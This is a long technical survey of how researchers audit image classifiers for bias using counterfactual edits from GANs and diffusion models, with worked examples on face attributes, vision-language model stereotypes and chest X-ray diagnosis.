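CelebA has a "male" label, so Denton and colleagues could have found a direction for it in the same way, but they chose not to. The label treats gender as binary and visible to anyone, and celebrities show a narrow range of gender expression. An edit along that direction would change several features together that people commonly read as signs of gender, such as makeup, hair and facial hair. Denton and colleagues feared that publishing the results would reinforce the view that men and women do and should look a certain way. They advise auditors to edit only observable facial characteristics, and they cite the same line of criticism that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann developed against counterfactual changes of sex.

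An auditor can say that the smile classifier relies directly on the appearance of makeup, subject to the problem with hair and beards. To say that it relies on sex through makeup, the auditor also needs evidence of who wears makeup in the photographs the classifier will be used on.

Many later auditors did edit gender. They measured how the classifier responds when a face is made more masculine or feminine, as a particular generator represents those traits. This is narrower than measuring how the classifier treats men and women.

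### Gender slopes

Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020), in *Gender Slopes*, tested four commercial image-labeling services: Google Vision, Amazon Rekognition, IBM Watson and Clarifai. They searched for images of people in 129 occupations, collected 64,500 pictures, and made more than 300,000 edited versions.

Joo and Kärkkäinen edit faces with a Fader network, which removes gender from the latent code and then redraws the face from that code and a separate gender value a. TabChange edits table rows in much the same way. To keep other features from changing, they also trained the network to take attributes such as smiling and age as separate values, which they held fixed, and pasted only the redrawn facial skin back into the original photograph.

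For each picture they made seven versions, from a = −2 (most feminine) to a = 2 (most masculine). Let y_k be the share of pictures that get a label such as "nurse" at step k, and y_c the share for the gender-neutral version in the middle. They fit a straight line to

z_k = y_k / y_c

against a, and its slope measures the sensitivity. Suppose a service labels 200 of 10,000 neutral faces "nurse", 215 at a = −1 and 185 at a = 1. The values of z are 1, 1.075 and 0.925, so the slope is −0.075, about what Google's service scored.

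| Label | Service | Gender slope |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secretary | Clarifai | −0.273 |
| Secretary | Google | −0.140 |
| Nurse | Google | −0.073 |
| Nurse | IBM | −0.046 |
| Nurse | Amazon | −0.031 |
| Engineer | Google | +0.038 |
| Scientist | Clarifai | +0.070 |
| Surgeon | Clarifai | +0.087 |
| Attorney | Amazon | +0.113 |
| Scientist | IBM | +0.254 |

Most slopes followed stereotypes, though IBM's service gave the labels "laborer" and "workman" slightly more often to feminine faces. Skewed training images are a plausible cause. In the researchers' image searches, 86% of the nurses were women and 92% of the chief executives were men.

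They made five versions of each face to vary race, and found the services less sensitive to it overall. But the largest slope of all was for race: IBM's label "woman orator" had a slope of −0.69 towards Black faces. "President of the U.S." (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323) also sloped towards Black faces, so the service may partly have been responding to a resemblance to Barack and Michelle Obama. Clarifai gave the labels "physician" (+0.053) and "beautiful" (+0.074) more often to whiter faces.

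Dividing by y_c makes labels comparable but hides how common each one is. In the example above, going from a = −1 to a = 1 changes the label for a net 30 pictures in 10,000, and the same slope for a rarer label could come from only a handful of pictures. Half the range of a lies outside the training data, which ran from −1 to 1. Because hair and clothing never change, the slopes don't measure the classifier's reliance on them. Some of the edited faces will also not match the rest of the picture.

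### Grids of faces rated by people

Denton and colleagues suggested asking people what an edit had changed, and Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues built their method around this question in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020). They wanted to explain why Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that three commercial gender classifiers made by far the most errors on dark-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru had tested the classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa. Almost no light-skinned woman in those portraits has short hair, so skin colour and hair length vary together.

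Balakrishnan and colleagues generated faces with StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces more realistic images. They found directions in its codes as Denton's team had, but their examples were 5,000 generated faces labelled by paid raters. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They corrected this by removing from each direction the part that lies along the others. If the hair direction is (0.8, 0.6) and the gender direction is (0, 1), subtracting the overlap leaves (0.8, 0). Moving along this new direction lengthens the hair without changing the second number, which stands for gender in this example.

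They then made 1,000 grids of eight faces each. Each grid varies one random face across every combination of light or dark skin, short or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Five people rated each face on each of eight scales, including age, makeup, facial hair and how fake the picture looked. With the 5,000 faces used to find the directions, that came to 520,000 ratings, which took about ten hours to collect and cost a little over $6,000 at 1.2 cents each.

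The ratings replace the generator's intentions. If the generator aimed at a woman and people saw a man, the face counted as a man. The researchers dropped faces that looked fake or ambiguous, then children and teenagers, which left 5,335. To separate the attributes that still varied together, they fitted a logistic regression:

log odds of an error = β₀ + Σ β_j · x_j

Each of the 17 variables x_j is 1 if raters saw a given feature (short hair, a beard, an age band) and 0 if not. β_j is the change in the log odds when that feature is present and the others stay the same.

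They trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset with a more even mix of races. On portraits of parliamentarians, both classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had, but on the grids, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age all had significant effects, and the classifiers misclassified women with short hair more often, whatever their skin colour.

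The two tests address different questions, so the second does not invalidate the first. The dark-skinned women in the portraits did get worse results. If these classifiers rely on hair length, and short hair is more common among the dark-skinned women they classify, then hair length acts as a proxy for skin colour. But the remedies differ. The portrait results suggest adding more dark-skinned women to the training data, while the grid results suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every race.

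The researchers found two flaws in their generated pictures that weaken the result. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair, which probably explains why longer hair did not lead to more errors for men. It also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. Nobody had rated the pictures for earrings, so the regression could not control for them, and a classifier that associates earrings with women would have made fewer errors on dark-skinned women. The experiment also used the team's own classifiers, so it cannot show why the commercial ones failed.

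*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) extended the approach to software that judges whether two pictures show the same person. It tested three public models using 48,000 pairs of generated faces and 555,000 human ratings.

### Pale skin and the "attractive" label

An edit can also follow an explicit causal graph. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) presents ImageCFGen, which encodes a picture together with its labelled attributes, changes one attribute, recomputes any others that depend on it, and passes the result to the generator. This applies the abduction, action and prediction steps to a picture. If the graph has an arrow from youth to grey hair, for example, making a person older can also turn their hair grey.

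Dash and colleagues audited a CelebA classifier that labels faces "attractive" or not, with 10,000 test photographs. In this audit the graph has no arrows between attributes. Skin tone, hair colour and bangs each affect the picture and nothing else, so the causal machinery did little more than hold the other attributes in the graph fixed. The researchers compared each edited face with the generator's reconstruction of the original, because the reconstruction loses detail and a comparison with the real photograph would have mixed that loss with the edit. Their measure is

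bias = Pr(label goes from 0 to 1) − Pr(label goes from 1 to 0)

where 1 means "attractive".

| Change to the picture | Labels that flipped | Flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | +0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | +0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | +0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | +0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
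| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | +0.073 |
| Bangs | 10.6% | 52.6% | +0.005 |
| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter picture | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Adding pale skin raised the bias by about 0.14 with black hair, 0.12 with brown and 0.09 with blond. (In describing the blond case, Dash and colleagues write that 74% of the flips went towards "not attractive", but the positive bias they report fits only the opposite direction.)

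The last two rows are controls, like the pet field in the imaginary loan form. Brightening the whole picture flipped more labels than any other change, but those flips were split evenly between the two directions, whereas the flips for pale skin mostly went towards "attractive". Dash and colleagues argue that a bias of zero satisfies counterfactual fairness, but a bias as close to zero as in these rows can occur even when a fifth of people get a different label.

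Pale skin in CelebA is also a weak proxy for race. Joo and Kärkkäinen note that the dataset mostly shows white people, so many of these edits may have contrasted a pale white face with a tanned one.

Dash and colleagues then retrained the classifier with a penalty for scoring a face and its edited copy differently. The bias for pale skin with black hair fell from 0.159 to 0.032, and accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.3%. But the same generator supplied both the training pairs and the test images, so the classifier may have learned to ignore that generator's version of pale skin and still respond to pale skin in real photographs. Dash and colleagues describe the method as a prototype not ready for deployment.

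### Edits described in words

Editing with a GAN requires a new direction for every attribute, while a diffusion model trained on captioned images can follow a written instruction. For example, *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) used the prompt "turn the woman into a man" and had five annotators filter the results.

Instructions to edit a face attribute often fail. Ramesh, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) documented this in *Synthetic Counterfactual Faces*. They generated six pictures of each of 800 people, 100 from each of eight groups defined by sex and ethnicity (East Asian, Indian, Black and white). They then asked for 19 changes to each picture, including sunglasses, a face mask, red hair and old age, for a total of 91,200 edited faces. One program discarded distorted faces. An age estimator and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, discarded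 faces that lacked the requested change or had changed in other ways. After these checks, 15,542 faces, or 17%, remained.

Human raters then checked 751 of the remaining faces, and 564 (75%) passed. This count is generous because a face needed only one rater's approval and the researchers gave many of the failures a second round. They excluded the 24 worst combinations of group and attribute from the audit. In the remaining combinations, 85% of the checked faces had passed.

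The audit covered an image model that other researchers had extracted from Instagram's Android app. The model scores a picture for hundreds of concepts. Adding sunglasses raised its "sunglass" score by 0.68 for East Asian men and by 0.39 for Black women. Adding a thick beard raised the "beard" score by 0.56 for East Asian men and by 0.13 for Indian men. Adding a face mask lowered the "face" score by 0.09 for Black men, 0.11 for white men, and between 0.16 and 0.22 for the other six groups.

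These gaps do not establish that the classifier relies on race or sex, because the researchers changed only an accessory and compared different people. The diffusion model may have drawn larger or darker sunglasses on some groups than on others, and some men may have already had more stubble. If the edit is stronger for some groups, the classifier's response will differ between groups even if it treats everyone alike. To separate the effect of uneven edits from unequal treatment by the classifier, an auditor would need raters to judge how conspicuous each edit is.

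Audits can also give different results on generated faces than on photographs. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) audits models that score how good a picture looks. Because changing a word in a prompt also changes composition, lighting and pose, it shifts the lightness of the skin pixels directly. On faces from a diffusion model, the asymmetry between the scorers' responses to lighter and darker skin was large, at −0.211. On real photographs it was only +0.032. An auditor who tested only generated faces would have reported a strong skin-tone preference that the scorers do not show on photographs.

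### Vision-language models as judges of faces

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question, and they act as classifiers when the question allows only a few answers. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, audited five of these models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They started with eight photographs for each of six occupations and used Nano Banana Pro, Google's image editor, to make ten versions of each person's face, one for every combination of five races and two genders. They instructed the editor to keep the clothes, pose, lighting, expression and background the same.

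The 480 pictures come from only 48 originals. On average, pixels inside the face changed about six times as much as those outside (0.141 against 0.022). GPT-4o's labels matched the intended race and gender in 97.9% of the pictures it labelled. In a check of expressions, 12.1% of the edited faces differed from the usual expression for that photograph.

In one task, the model was given two versions of the same person and chose which one looked higher-income, which looked better educated, or which it would be more comfortable approaching for directions. Each pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers discarded inconsistent answers and refusals, 19.2% in all. The table shows how often the favoured group won, averaged over all 45 pairings of the ten groups and converted from the paper's polarization index. With 48 photographs per pairing, random choices would score about 56%.

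| Model | Income | Education | Approachability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 92% | 68% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 89% | 72% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 89% | 68% | 76% |
| Qwen 3 VL Plus | 88% | 75% | 79% |

On income, the models tended to prefer white men's faces and reject Black women's. On approachability, they preferred women's.

These figures are less alarming than they look because the prompt called for stereotyped judgments. It presented the task as part of a study of stereotypes and instructed the model to approximate how people might judge others by appearance, even if the judgments were socially undesirable. A model that does this accurately will reproduce stereotypes it would not necessarily act on. Chen and colleagues report that the results held under other wordings. Even so, when the model must choose between two versions of the same person, even a very slight preference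 leads it to pick the same version almost every time.

In another task, closer to a real decision, the model acts as a hiring manager and recommends a salary from a portrait and a short biography that gives no clue to race or gender. Chen and colleagues combined every portrait with 50 biographies for the same occupation, for a total of 24,000 cases. Changing only the face shifted the recommended salary. The shift was largest for chief executives, where some models recommended much lower salaries for people who were not white. In other occupations the race gaps shrank or reversed, and gender gaps were usually smaller. Each occupation had only eight photographs, so the differences between occupations may be partly due to the particular photographs used.

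In a third task, the model picked a salary bracket for a single face. The gap between men and women was 12.9% over all pictures, 11.2% where the edited face matched the gender of the person originally photographed, and 14.8% where it didn't. So a mismatch between face and body widens the gap somewhat but doesn't create it. Mirroring changed the salary answer for 18% of the pictures tested but didn't significantly change the differences between groups.

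Chen and colleagues also compared their edited pictures with VisBias, an earlier set of unedited photographs. They measured how far Gemini's salary answers for each group differed from its answers overall. The difference for Black people was 19.4 with VisBias and 3.9 with edited faces, and for men it was 11.7 and 4.7. Clothing and background may explain much of the larger differences with VisBias, although the two sets also show different people. The education results were mixed, and the difference for Black people was larger with edited faces (4.9 against 2.5).

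### Chest X-rays, where nobody can check the edit

Programs can often tell a patient's race from a medical image, which doctors cannot do, and researchers still don't know exactly how. A diagnostic model could therefore rely on race without anyone noticing. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, test for such reliance with a diffusion model that redraws a chest X-ray as if the patient had a different self-reported race or sex. The diffusion model works on latent codes, and an extra network first shifts each code to remove as much information about the attribute as it can.

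They then run the diagnostic model on each X-ray and its counterfactual and apply a standard statistical test to the differences. For yes-or-no diagnoses this is the paired t-test:

t = (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √n)

Suppose the edit changes 30 of 1,000 X-ray diagnoses from "no" to "yes" and 10 from "yes" to "no". The average difference is 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.2, and t is about 3.2, well above the usual cut-off of 1.96. If 20 diagnoses changed in each direction, t would be zero, so this test also misses reliance when the changes cancel out.

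Ma and colleagues tried the method on models with different amounts of built-in bias, using artificial images and two large collections of chest X-rays.

| Images | Strongly biased models detected | Fair or least biased models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial | 96.1% of biased models | 22.0% |
| CheXpert | 96.3% | 15.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR | 95.7% | 14.7% |

A false alarm rate of 15% is high for an audit. If 20 of 100 hospital models were strongly biased and the other 80 hardly at all, the test would flag about 19 of the biased models and 12 of the others, so more than a third of its alarms would be wrong. The test is better for deciding which models to investigate than for accusing one of discrimination.

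The method also assumes that race or sex is independent of everything else that shapes the image, including anatomy. That is hard to accept for sex, which affects the size of the heart and the tissue in front of the lungs. Human raters caught stray beards in the face grids, but they cannot check X-rays edited for race in the same way, because people cannot see race in an X-ray.

Generators may also lose rare signs of disease. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, added small artificial marks to a few training images and looked for them in the output of diffusion models. The models either never produced the marks or reproduced them only as part of a copied training image. The study concerned new images rather than edits, but a generator that loses rare features could also erase a patient's unusual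 lesion while changing their race, and the auditor would then attribute the new diagnosis to race. To check for this, the auditor can first have the generator redraw the X-ray with the patient's race unchanged, as Dash and colleagues do with faces, and see whether the diagnosis changes.

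## Searching a generative model for the edit that flips an image classifier

An auditor who edits makeup or skin tone must already suspect that those attributes affect the classifier. The reverse procedure searches for the smallest edit to a photograph that flips the classifier's label, and the auditor then examines what changed. Searching over individual pixels usually produces invisible noise, so these methods search the latent codes of a generative model instead.

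### Following the gradient into the latent code

A generator G turns a latent code z into a picture x, and the classifier f turns the picture into a score, so every code has a score f(G(z)). The gradient of that score is

∇_z f(G(z)) = Jᵀ · ∇_x f(x)

where J records how far each pixel moves when each number in the code changes. An adversarial attack on pixels follows ∇_x f(x) directly. Multiplying by Jᵀ turns it into a direction in the code.

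In *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023) calculate this gradient only once. They encode a photograph, subtract a multiple λ of the gradient from its code, and raise λ until the score has dropped by 0.6 or starts to rise again. They chose 0.6 because an edit that barely crosses the threshold is sometimes too small to be useful.

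Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, take up to 20 steps. Their tool, DiVE, looks for a change ε to the code that solves

min over ε: loss(f(G(z + ε)), y′) + λ · ( ‖x − G(z + ε)‖₁ + γ · ‖ε‖₁ )

The first term is small when the classifier gives the target label y′. The bracket measures closeness, first as the sum of pixel differences and then as the sum of changes to the code. The formula has no term for realism, because DiVE relies on the generator to produce only realistic faces. Another term, left out here, makes DiVE return several edits that move the code in different directions.

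Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train a new generator for each classifier they examine. The auditor asks for a score, such as 0.9 for "smiling", and the generator redraws the face to get it. Training penalises the generator for three failings:

- **Realism:** a second network can tell its faces from real ones.
- **Label:** the classifier's score for the new face misses the requested score.
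- **Closeness:** the original face doesn't come back when the auditor requests no change or reverses an edit.

As with tables, the closeness term can hide a classifier's reliance on an attribute. Suppose raising the first number in the code by 1 widens the smile and raises a smile classifier's score by 0.4, while raising the second by 1 lightens the hair and raises the score by 0.3. A face scores 0.1 and needs 0.5 to flip the classification. Moving straight along the gradient raises the two numbers by 0.64 and 0.48, so the new face has a wider smile and lighter hair, and the auditor learns that hair colour matters. Minimising the sum of absolute changes instead raises the first number by 1 and leaves the second alone. The new face then has only a wider smile, so the auditor doesn't see that hair colour also affects the score.

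### Denoising towards another label

Newer methods often use guided diffusion, like the diffusion method for table rows described earlier. They add enough noise to the photograph to hide its details but keep its general layout, then steer the picture towards the target label as they remove the noise. One denoising step can take the form

x_(t−1) = μ(x_t) + σ_t² · ( s · ∇ log p(y′ | x_t) − c · ∇ d(x_t, x) ) + σ_t · noise

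Here μ(x_t) is the diffusion model's prediction, which keeps the image realistic. The classifier's probability p(y′ | x_t) moves the image toward the target label y′, and the distance d keeps it close to the original, with s and c setting the strengths of these two terms. The noise level σ_t shrinks over the steps. Ordinary classifiers are trained on clean images, so many methods first use the diffusion model to estimate the finished image, then compute the classifier's gradient on that estimate.

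*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a 2026 review, reports that guided diffusion produces realistic, varied edits without the artefacts of adversarial attacks. It also notes that researchers developed the techniques on benchmark images rather than clinical ones. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) tested them on retinal images, and ophthalmology specialists could hardly tell the edited images from real ones.

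A realistic edit doesn't necessarily reveal which features the classifier uses. A diffusion model steered towards a "diseased" classification may add every sign that usually accompanies the disease, including signs the classifier doesn't use. To test whether a method can detect reliance, researchers need a classifier for which they already know which features it uses.

### A smile classifier with a planted link to gender

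Singla and colleagues made such a classifier from CelebA, the celebrity photographs used in many of the earlier audits. They trained one smile classifier on a selection in which all the smiling faces were male, and another on a selection balanced by gender. They then edited faces from the same validation set to change each classifier's label. A third classifier judged each person's apparent gender before and after the edit, and the score is the share of edits that changed it:

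(1/n) · Σ 1[g(x′) ≠ g(x)]

where g is the gender classifier, x the original face and x′ the edited one.

Rodríguez and colleagues repeated the test with DiVE. They also measured the planted bias directly by comparing the smile classifier's accuracy on men and on women.

| Smile classifier and direction of edit | Progressive Exaggeration | DiVE | Accuracy gap between men and women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
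| Biased, towards smiling | 12% | 22% | 75 points |
| Biased, away from smiling | 35% | 36% | 67 points |
| Balanced, towards smiling | 7% | 10% | 4 points |
| Balanced, away from smiling | 8% | 7% | 0 points |

In a real audit, nobody would know whether 12% was high or low, because an edit can change apparent gender for three reasons: the smile classifier relies on gender, the generator links smiling with gender, or the gender classifier makes a mistake. Only the last two should affect the balanced classifier's results, so its 7% to 10% serves as a false alarm rate. Progressive Exaggeration's 35% is well above that rate, but its 12% is only slightly above it.

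The comparison is less fair for Progressive Exaggeration than for DiVE. According to Rodríguez and colleagues, Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator on the same data as the classifier. A generator whose only smiling training examples are men may turn a woman into a man when it adds a smile, whatever the classifier does. Singla and colleagues acknowledge that a generator reproduces bias in its training data. DiVE's generator was not trained on the biased selection, so DiVE's differences of 12 and 29 percentage points between the two classifiers are better evidence that the method detects the classifier's own reliance on apparent gender.

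Rodríguez and colleagues treat the accuracy gap as the true size of the bias, which the scores should approach. DiVE's scores for the biased classifier are only about 30% and 54% of the gap, but the scores and the gap need not match. Adding a smile may be enough to get an unsmiling man labeled "smiling", so the search doesn't change his gender, even though the classifier would not have given that label to a woman with the same smile. A low score therefore doesn't rule out bias in a classifier, just as a minimal edit to Maria's income didn't rule it out at the bank.

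The apparent gender of the edited faces can also exaggerate the effect of the edits. After DiVE edited faces towards "smiling" for the biased classifier, 89% of them looked male, but only 22% had changed gender. If both figures cover the same edits, at least 67% of the faces looked male from the start.

Singla and colleagues then tested whether people could see the bias. They showed crowd workers edits of 200 faces for each classifier and asked whether only the smile was changing or both the smile and the gender. By majority of eight votes, the workers answered "smile and gender" for 12.5% of the biased classifier's faces and none of the balanced classifier's. At that rate, which is close to the lower of the scores in the table, an auditor who looked at five faces would have about an even chance of noticing nothing. Singla and colleagues found the change much easier to see beside the balanced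 classifier's edit of the same face, which an auditor would not normally have.

### Getting past the obvious edit

The most common answer from such a search is that a smile classifier responds to smiles. Rodríguez and colleagues call these edits trivial and try to steer DiVE away from them. They first measure how strongly each number in the code influences the classifier, using the Fisher information matrix

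F = average of g · gᵀ

where g is the gradient of the log of the classifier's probability with respect to the code. The diagonal entries give each number's influence, and the other entries indicate which numbers influence the classifier together. DiVE uses them to sort the numbers into groups and makes a separate edit for each group, holding all the others fixed. In the example above, one edit would widen the smile, and another would lighten the hair by 1.33 units because it could not touch the smile. Russell's search for table rows gets a similar effect by forbidding the last answer and searching again.

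In a test on a classifier that labels faces "young", an edit counted as non-trivial if it flipped the classifier's label but a separate model, assumed to be more reliable, disagreed with the new label. By this measure, 5% of Progressive Exaggeration's edits were non-trivial, compared with 44% for plain DiVE and 51% for the version with groups.

The advantage of grouping looks smaller when people judge the edits. In a separate test covering many attributes, 20 people judged whether edited faces still had the attribute in question. They disagreed with the classifier on 38.7% of plain DiVE's edits and 41.9% of the grouped version's. Their answers correlated only weakly with the separate model's (0.17 to 0.37 across the methods), so that model is a poor substitute for a human judge. Rodríguez and colleagues also warn that one edit per group can miss a cue, and suggest making more groups or more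 edits per group.

### Searching along directions that have names

An auditor who gets back a changed face still has to work out which changes matter. Some methods make this easier by searching along directions that each control one visible feature. They use StyleGAN, the family of generators that produced the grids of rated faces in the previous section. In StyleGAN, a long list of numbers called style coordinates controls the picture, and many of these coordinates each affect just one feature, such as the width of the eyes.

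StylEx uses the classifier under audit when training a StyleGAN, so that the style coordinates represent features the classifier responds to. It then changes one coordinate at a time and ranks the coordinates by how much each changes the classifier's score. People look at the images for the highest-ranked coordinates and name each coordinate. If changing the top coordinate for a hiring classifier lengthened the hair, the auditor would have found a possible proxy for sex without having thought of hair beforehand.

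*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* criticises this approach for needing a new generator for every classifier and people to name the coordinates. Its own tool, ZOOM, lets the auditor type the names first. It uses CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space. To find the direction for "eyeglasses", ZOOM takes CLIP's representation of a neutral phrase with the word added and subtracts the representation of the phrase alone. It then finds the style coordinates that change a picture in the same way. The edited picture is

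x′ = G(s + Σ w_i · d_i)

where s is the original list of style coordinates, d_i is the direction for the i-th attribute and w_i is how far to move along it. The search adjusts the w_i by gradient descent on a loss with three terms. The first rewards a changed label, and the second keeps the general structure of the picture. The third uses CLIP to keep the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect. When ZOOM audits an eyeglasses classifier, for example, it may not add or remove glasses, so a flip should mean that something else misled the classifier.

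ZOOM also measures the classifier's sensitivity to each attribute by searching along that attribute's direction alone and averaging the resulting change in the classifier's score over many generated faces. An age classifier tended to classify faces as older when ZOOM shortened the hair or made the expression less joyful. An eyeglasses classifier was sensitive to bushy eyebrows, perhaps because eyebrows are where the top of the frame would be.

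The researchers also tested planted biases. They trained an age classifier on photographs in which nearly all the young people had bangs and nearly all the others did not, and bangs had the highest sensitivity score. A search with a different generator, trained on labelled attributes, also ranked bangs first but gave the other attributes lower scores. The researchers think the second generator separates attributes better. Some of ZOOM's scores for the other attributes may therefore reflect entanglement in its generator rather than the classifier's behavior.

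They used CLIP to check whether each edit had changed only the intended attribute. CLIP had also helped to choose the directions, so this check could miss cases where CLIP confuses one attribute with another.

ZOOM does not require the auditor to collect labelled photographs, but it can only report attributes that someone typed in. As with attribute edits, the auditor still has to list the suspected attributes first.

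### Long blonde hair

Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power*, audited a classifier that labels faces male or female. Their generator takes a photograph and a list of attribute values, such as hair colour and age. The search changes those values and measures three things:

- how realistic the new face is, according to the network that helped train the generator
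- how far it moves the classifier's score
- how much the attribute values changed

A genetic search keeps every edit that no other edit matches or beats on all three criteria, rather than adding the criteria up with fixed weights. The search needs only the classifier's scores and gives the auditor up to 100 edits, some subtle and some drastic.

They ran it on a photograph of the actor Viggo Mortensen. The most realistic edits tended to add glasses or a smile, and the edits that pushed the score furthest towards "female" gave him long blonde hair. In the training data, most people with blonde hair and either glasses or a smile were women, so the classifier may have learned these features as signs of a woman. But the audit used a single photograph, so it doesn't show how often hair would change the label.

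In an earlier audit, *Plausible Counterfactuals*, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser (2020) also changed the training data. Their search kept giving men blonde hair and darkening women's hair, so they removed every blonde woman from the training photographs, retrained the classifier and repeated the search. The "male" score now fell even for edited men whose hair was not blonde. The edits that turned a woman into a man used other features, such as bangs and age, although hair colour still seemed to have some influence. This supports the idea that the classifier learned the hair-colour cue from the data, but they show only a few faces and do not count how often each edit occurred.

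Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser let the search change thirteen attributes, including gender, so it could make a man look like a woman, and the classifier would be right to relabel him. Hair length was not on the list. If the later audit used the same list, the generator lengthened Mortensen's hair without any instruction, probably because most of the blonde people in its training data were women with long hair. The classifier may have responded to the length rather than the colour.

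### Dermatologists describe the edits

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless marks that look similar. A generative model altered images of skin until a classifier's prediction changed. Dermatologists then described the differences in medical terms, because an auditor without medical training may not understand what the edits mean.

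The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the mark, but also on features that should not matter, including the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. A team that tested only textbook signs would probably not have thought of either.

Both cues could be worth following up in an audit for age or race, because skin texture changes with age and a shift in colour balance can make the same skin look lighter or darker. As with any suspected proxy, the auditor would need data on how the cue varies with age or race among the patients.

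Stanford's institute for human-centred AI expects the approach to carry over to radiology. It may work for signs of disease, but if a classifier relied on whatever reveals race in an X-ray, the doctors might see nothing they could describe.

### Letting other classifiers read the edits

Experts can look at only a limited number of pictures. Cohen and colleagues instead run each edited picture through other classifiers and see whose scores move along with the first one's. For a classifier f_b under audit and another classifier f₁, they calculate

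relative change = (f₁(x′) − f₁(x)) / (f_b(x′) − f_b(x))

where x is the reconstructed original and x′ the edited picture. If an edit lowers the smile score by 0.6 and the "male" score by 0.3, the relative change is 0.5.

They applied this to 40 face classifiers trained on CelebA, using 400 images for each. The labels "male" and "big nose" often occur together in the data, yet edits that changed one score hardly affected the other. "Pointy nose" and "smiling" are only weakly correlated in the data, but edits changed both scores. An auditor who looked only at correlations in the training data would have suspected the first pair and ignored the second.

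The 40 classifiers are identical except for their final layer, so an edit that disturbs the shared layers can move several scores at once. The scores are therefore not independent evidence.

Cohen and colleagues also planted a bias by adding 0.3 times an "arched eyebrows" score to a smile score. On one example face, the relative change for arched eyebrows was 0.01 with the original smile classifier and 0.97 with the altered one. The method detected the addition, but 0.97 overstates its importance, because the eyebrow score supplied only about 29% of the total change (0.3 × 0.97).

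The measure was also used to check a repair. A blond-hair classifier that had learned a link to gender had an average relative change of −0.052 with the "male" classifier. The link was already faint on this measure, since an edit that lowered the blond-hair score by 0.6 raised the "male" score by only about 0.03. After training with a method designed to weaken such links, the average relative change was 0.025.

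A second classifier can also share the first one's biases. If a gender classifier associates long hair with women, it will indicate a change of gender whenever an edit lengthens someone's hair. Cohen and colleagues suggest using several classifiers for the same attribute, trained on different data. The planted smile test has the same weakness, because a gender classifier that is perfect on real photographs may still misclassify edited ones.

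### From a suspicious picture to a testable claim

Suppose a search on a hiring classifier turns a rejected woman's photograph into an accepted one, and the new image shows shorter hair, a heavier jaw and a darker jacket. The label depends on at least one of these changes, or on something less obvious, but the image does not show which. The auditor can adapt the restoration check by undoing one change at a time. If lengthening the hair again brings back the rejection, the acceptance of this image depended on the shorter hair. Undoing one change is harder in an image than in a table, because the generator may alter the jaw while it lengthens the hair.

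Once the auditor suspects a specific attribute, such as hair length, they can edit it in a random sample of photographs and measure how often the label changes and in which direction. The sample should exclude the photographs that raised the suspicion, because the search selected edits that had already changed the label. If the effect also appears in the new sample, the auditor can say that the classifier relies on the appearance of hair length. As with makeup, a claim about sex needs separate evidence about the real applicants.

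## Checking that an edited image changed only the intended attribute

Suppose a hiring classifier accepts anyone who scores at least 0.60. An auditor edits a woman's photograph so that she looks like a man, and her score falls from 0.62 to 0.50. The classifier may rely on apparent sex, or it may be responding to something else the generator changed. When the generator redraws the photograph without any edit, she scores 0.59, so redrawing alone turns an acceptance into a rejection. When the auditor also removes her make-up, and nothing else, she scores 0.52. If the effects are additive, redrawing explains 0.03 of the drop, make-up 0.07, and her jaw, brow and other features the remaining 0.02. An auditor who compared only the original photograph with the final image would have attributed the whole 0.12 drop to sex.

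### Where the unwanted changes come from

One cause is correlation in the training data. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, reproduced it with coloured handwritten digits. They gave each digit its own hue, with slight random variation, and trained generators to change the digit but not the colour. For one of their generators, the table shows how far the edited picture's hue was from the correct one, as a percentage of the full hue range.

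| Training pictures | Hue error after changing the digit | Hue error after rebalancing the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour independent of digit | 1.5% | not needed |
| Each digit has its own colour | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Each digit has its own colour, except for 1% coloured at random | 3.9% | 3.1% |

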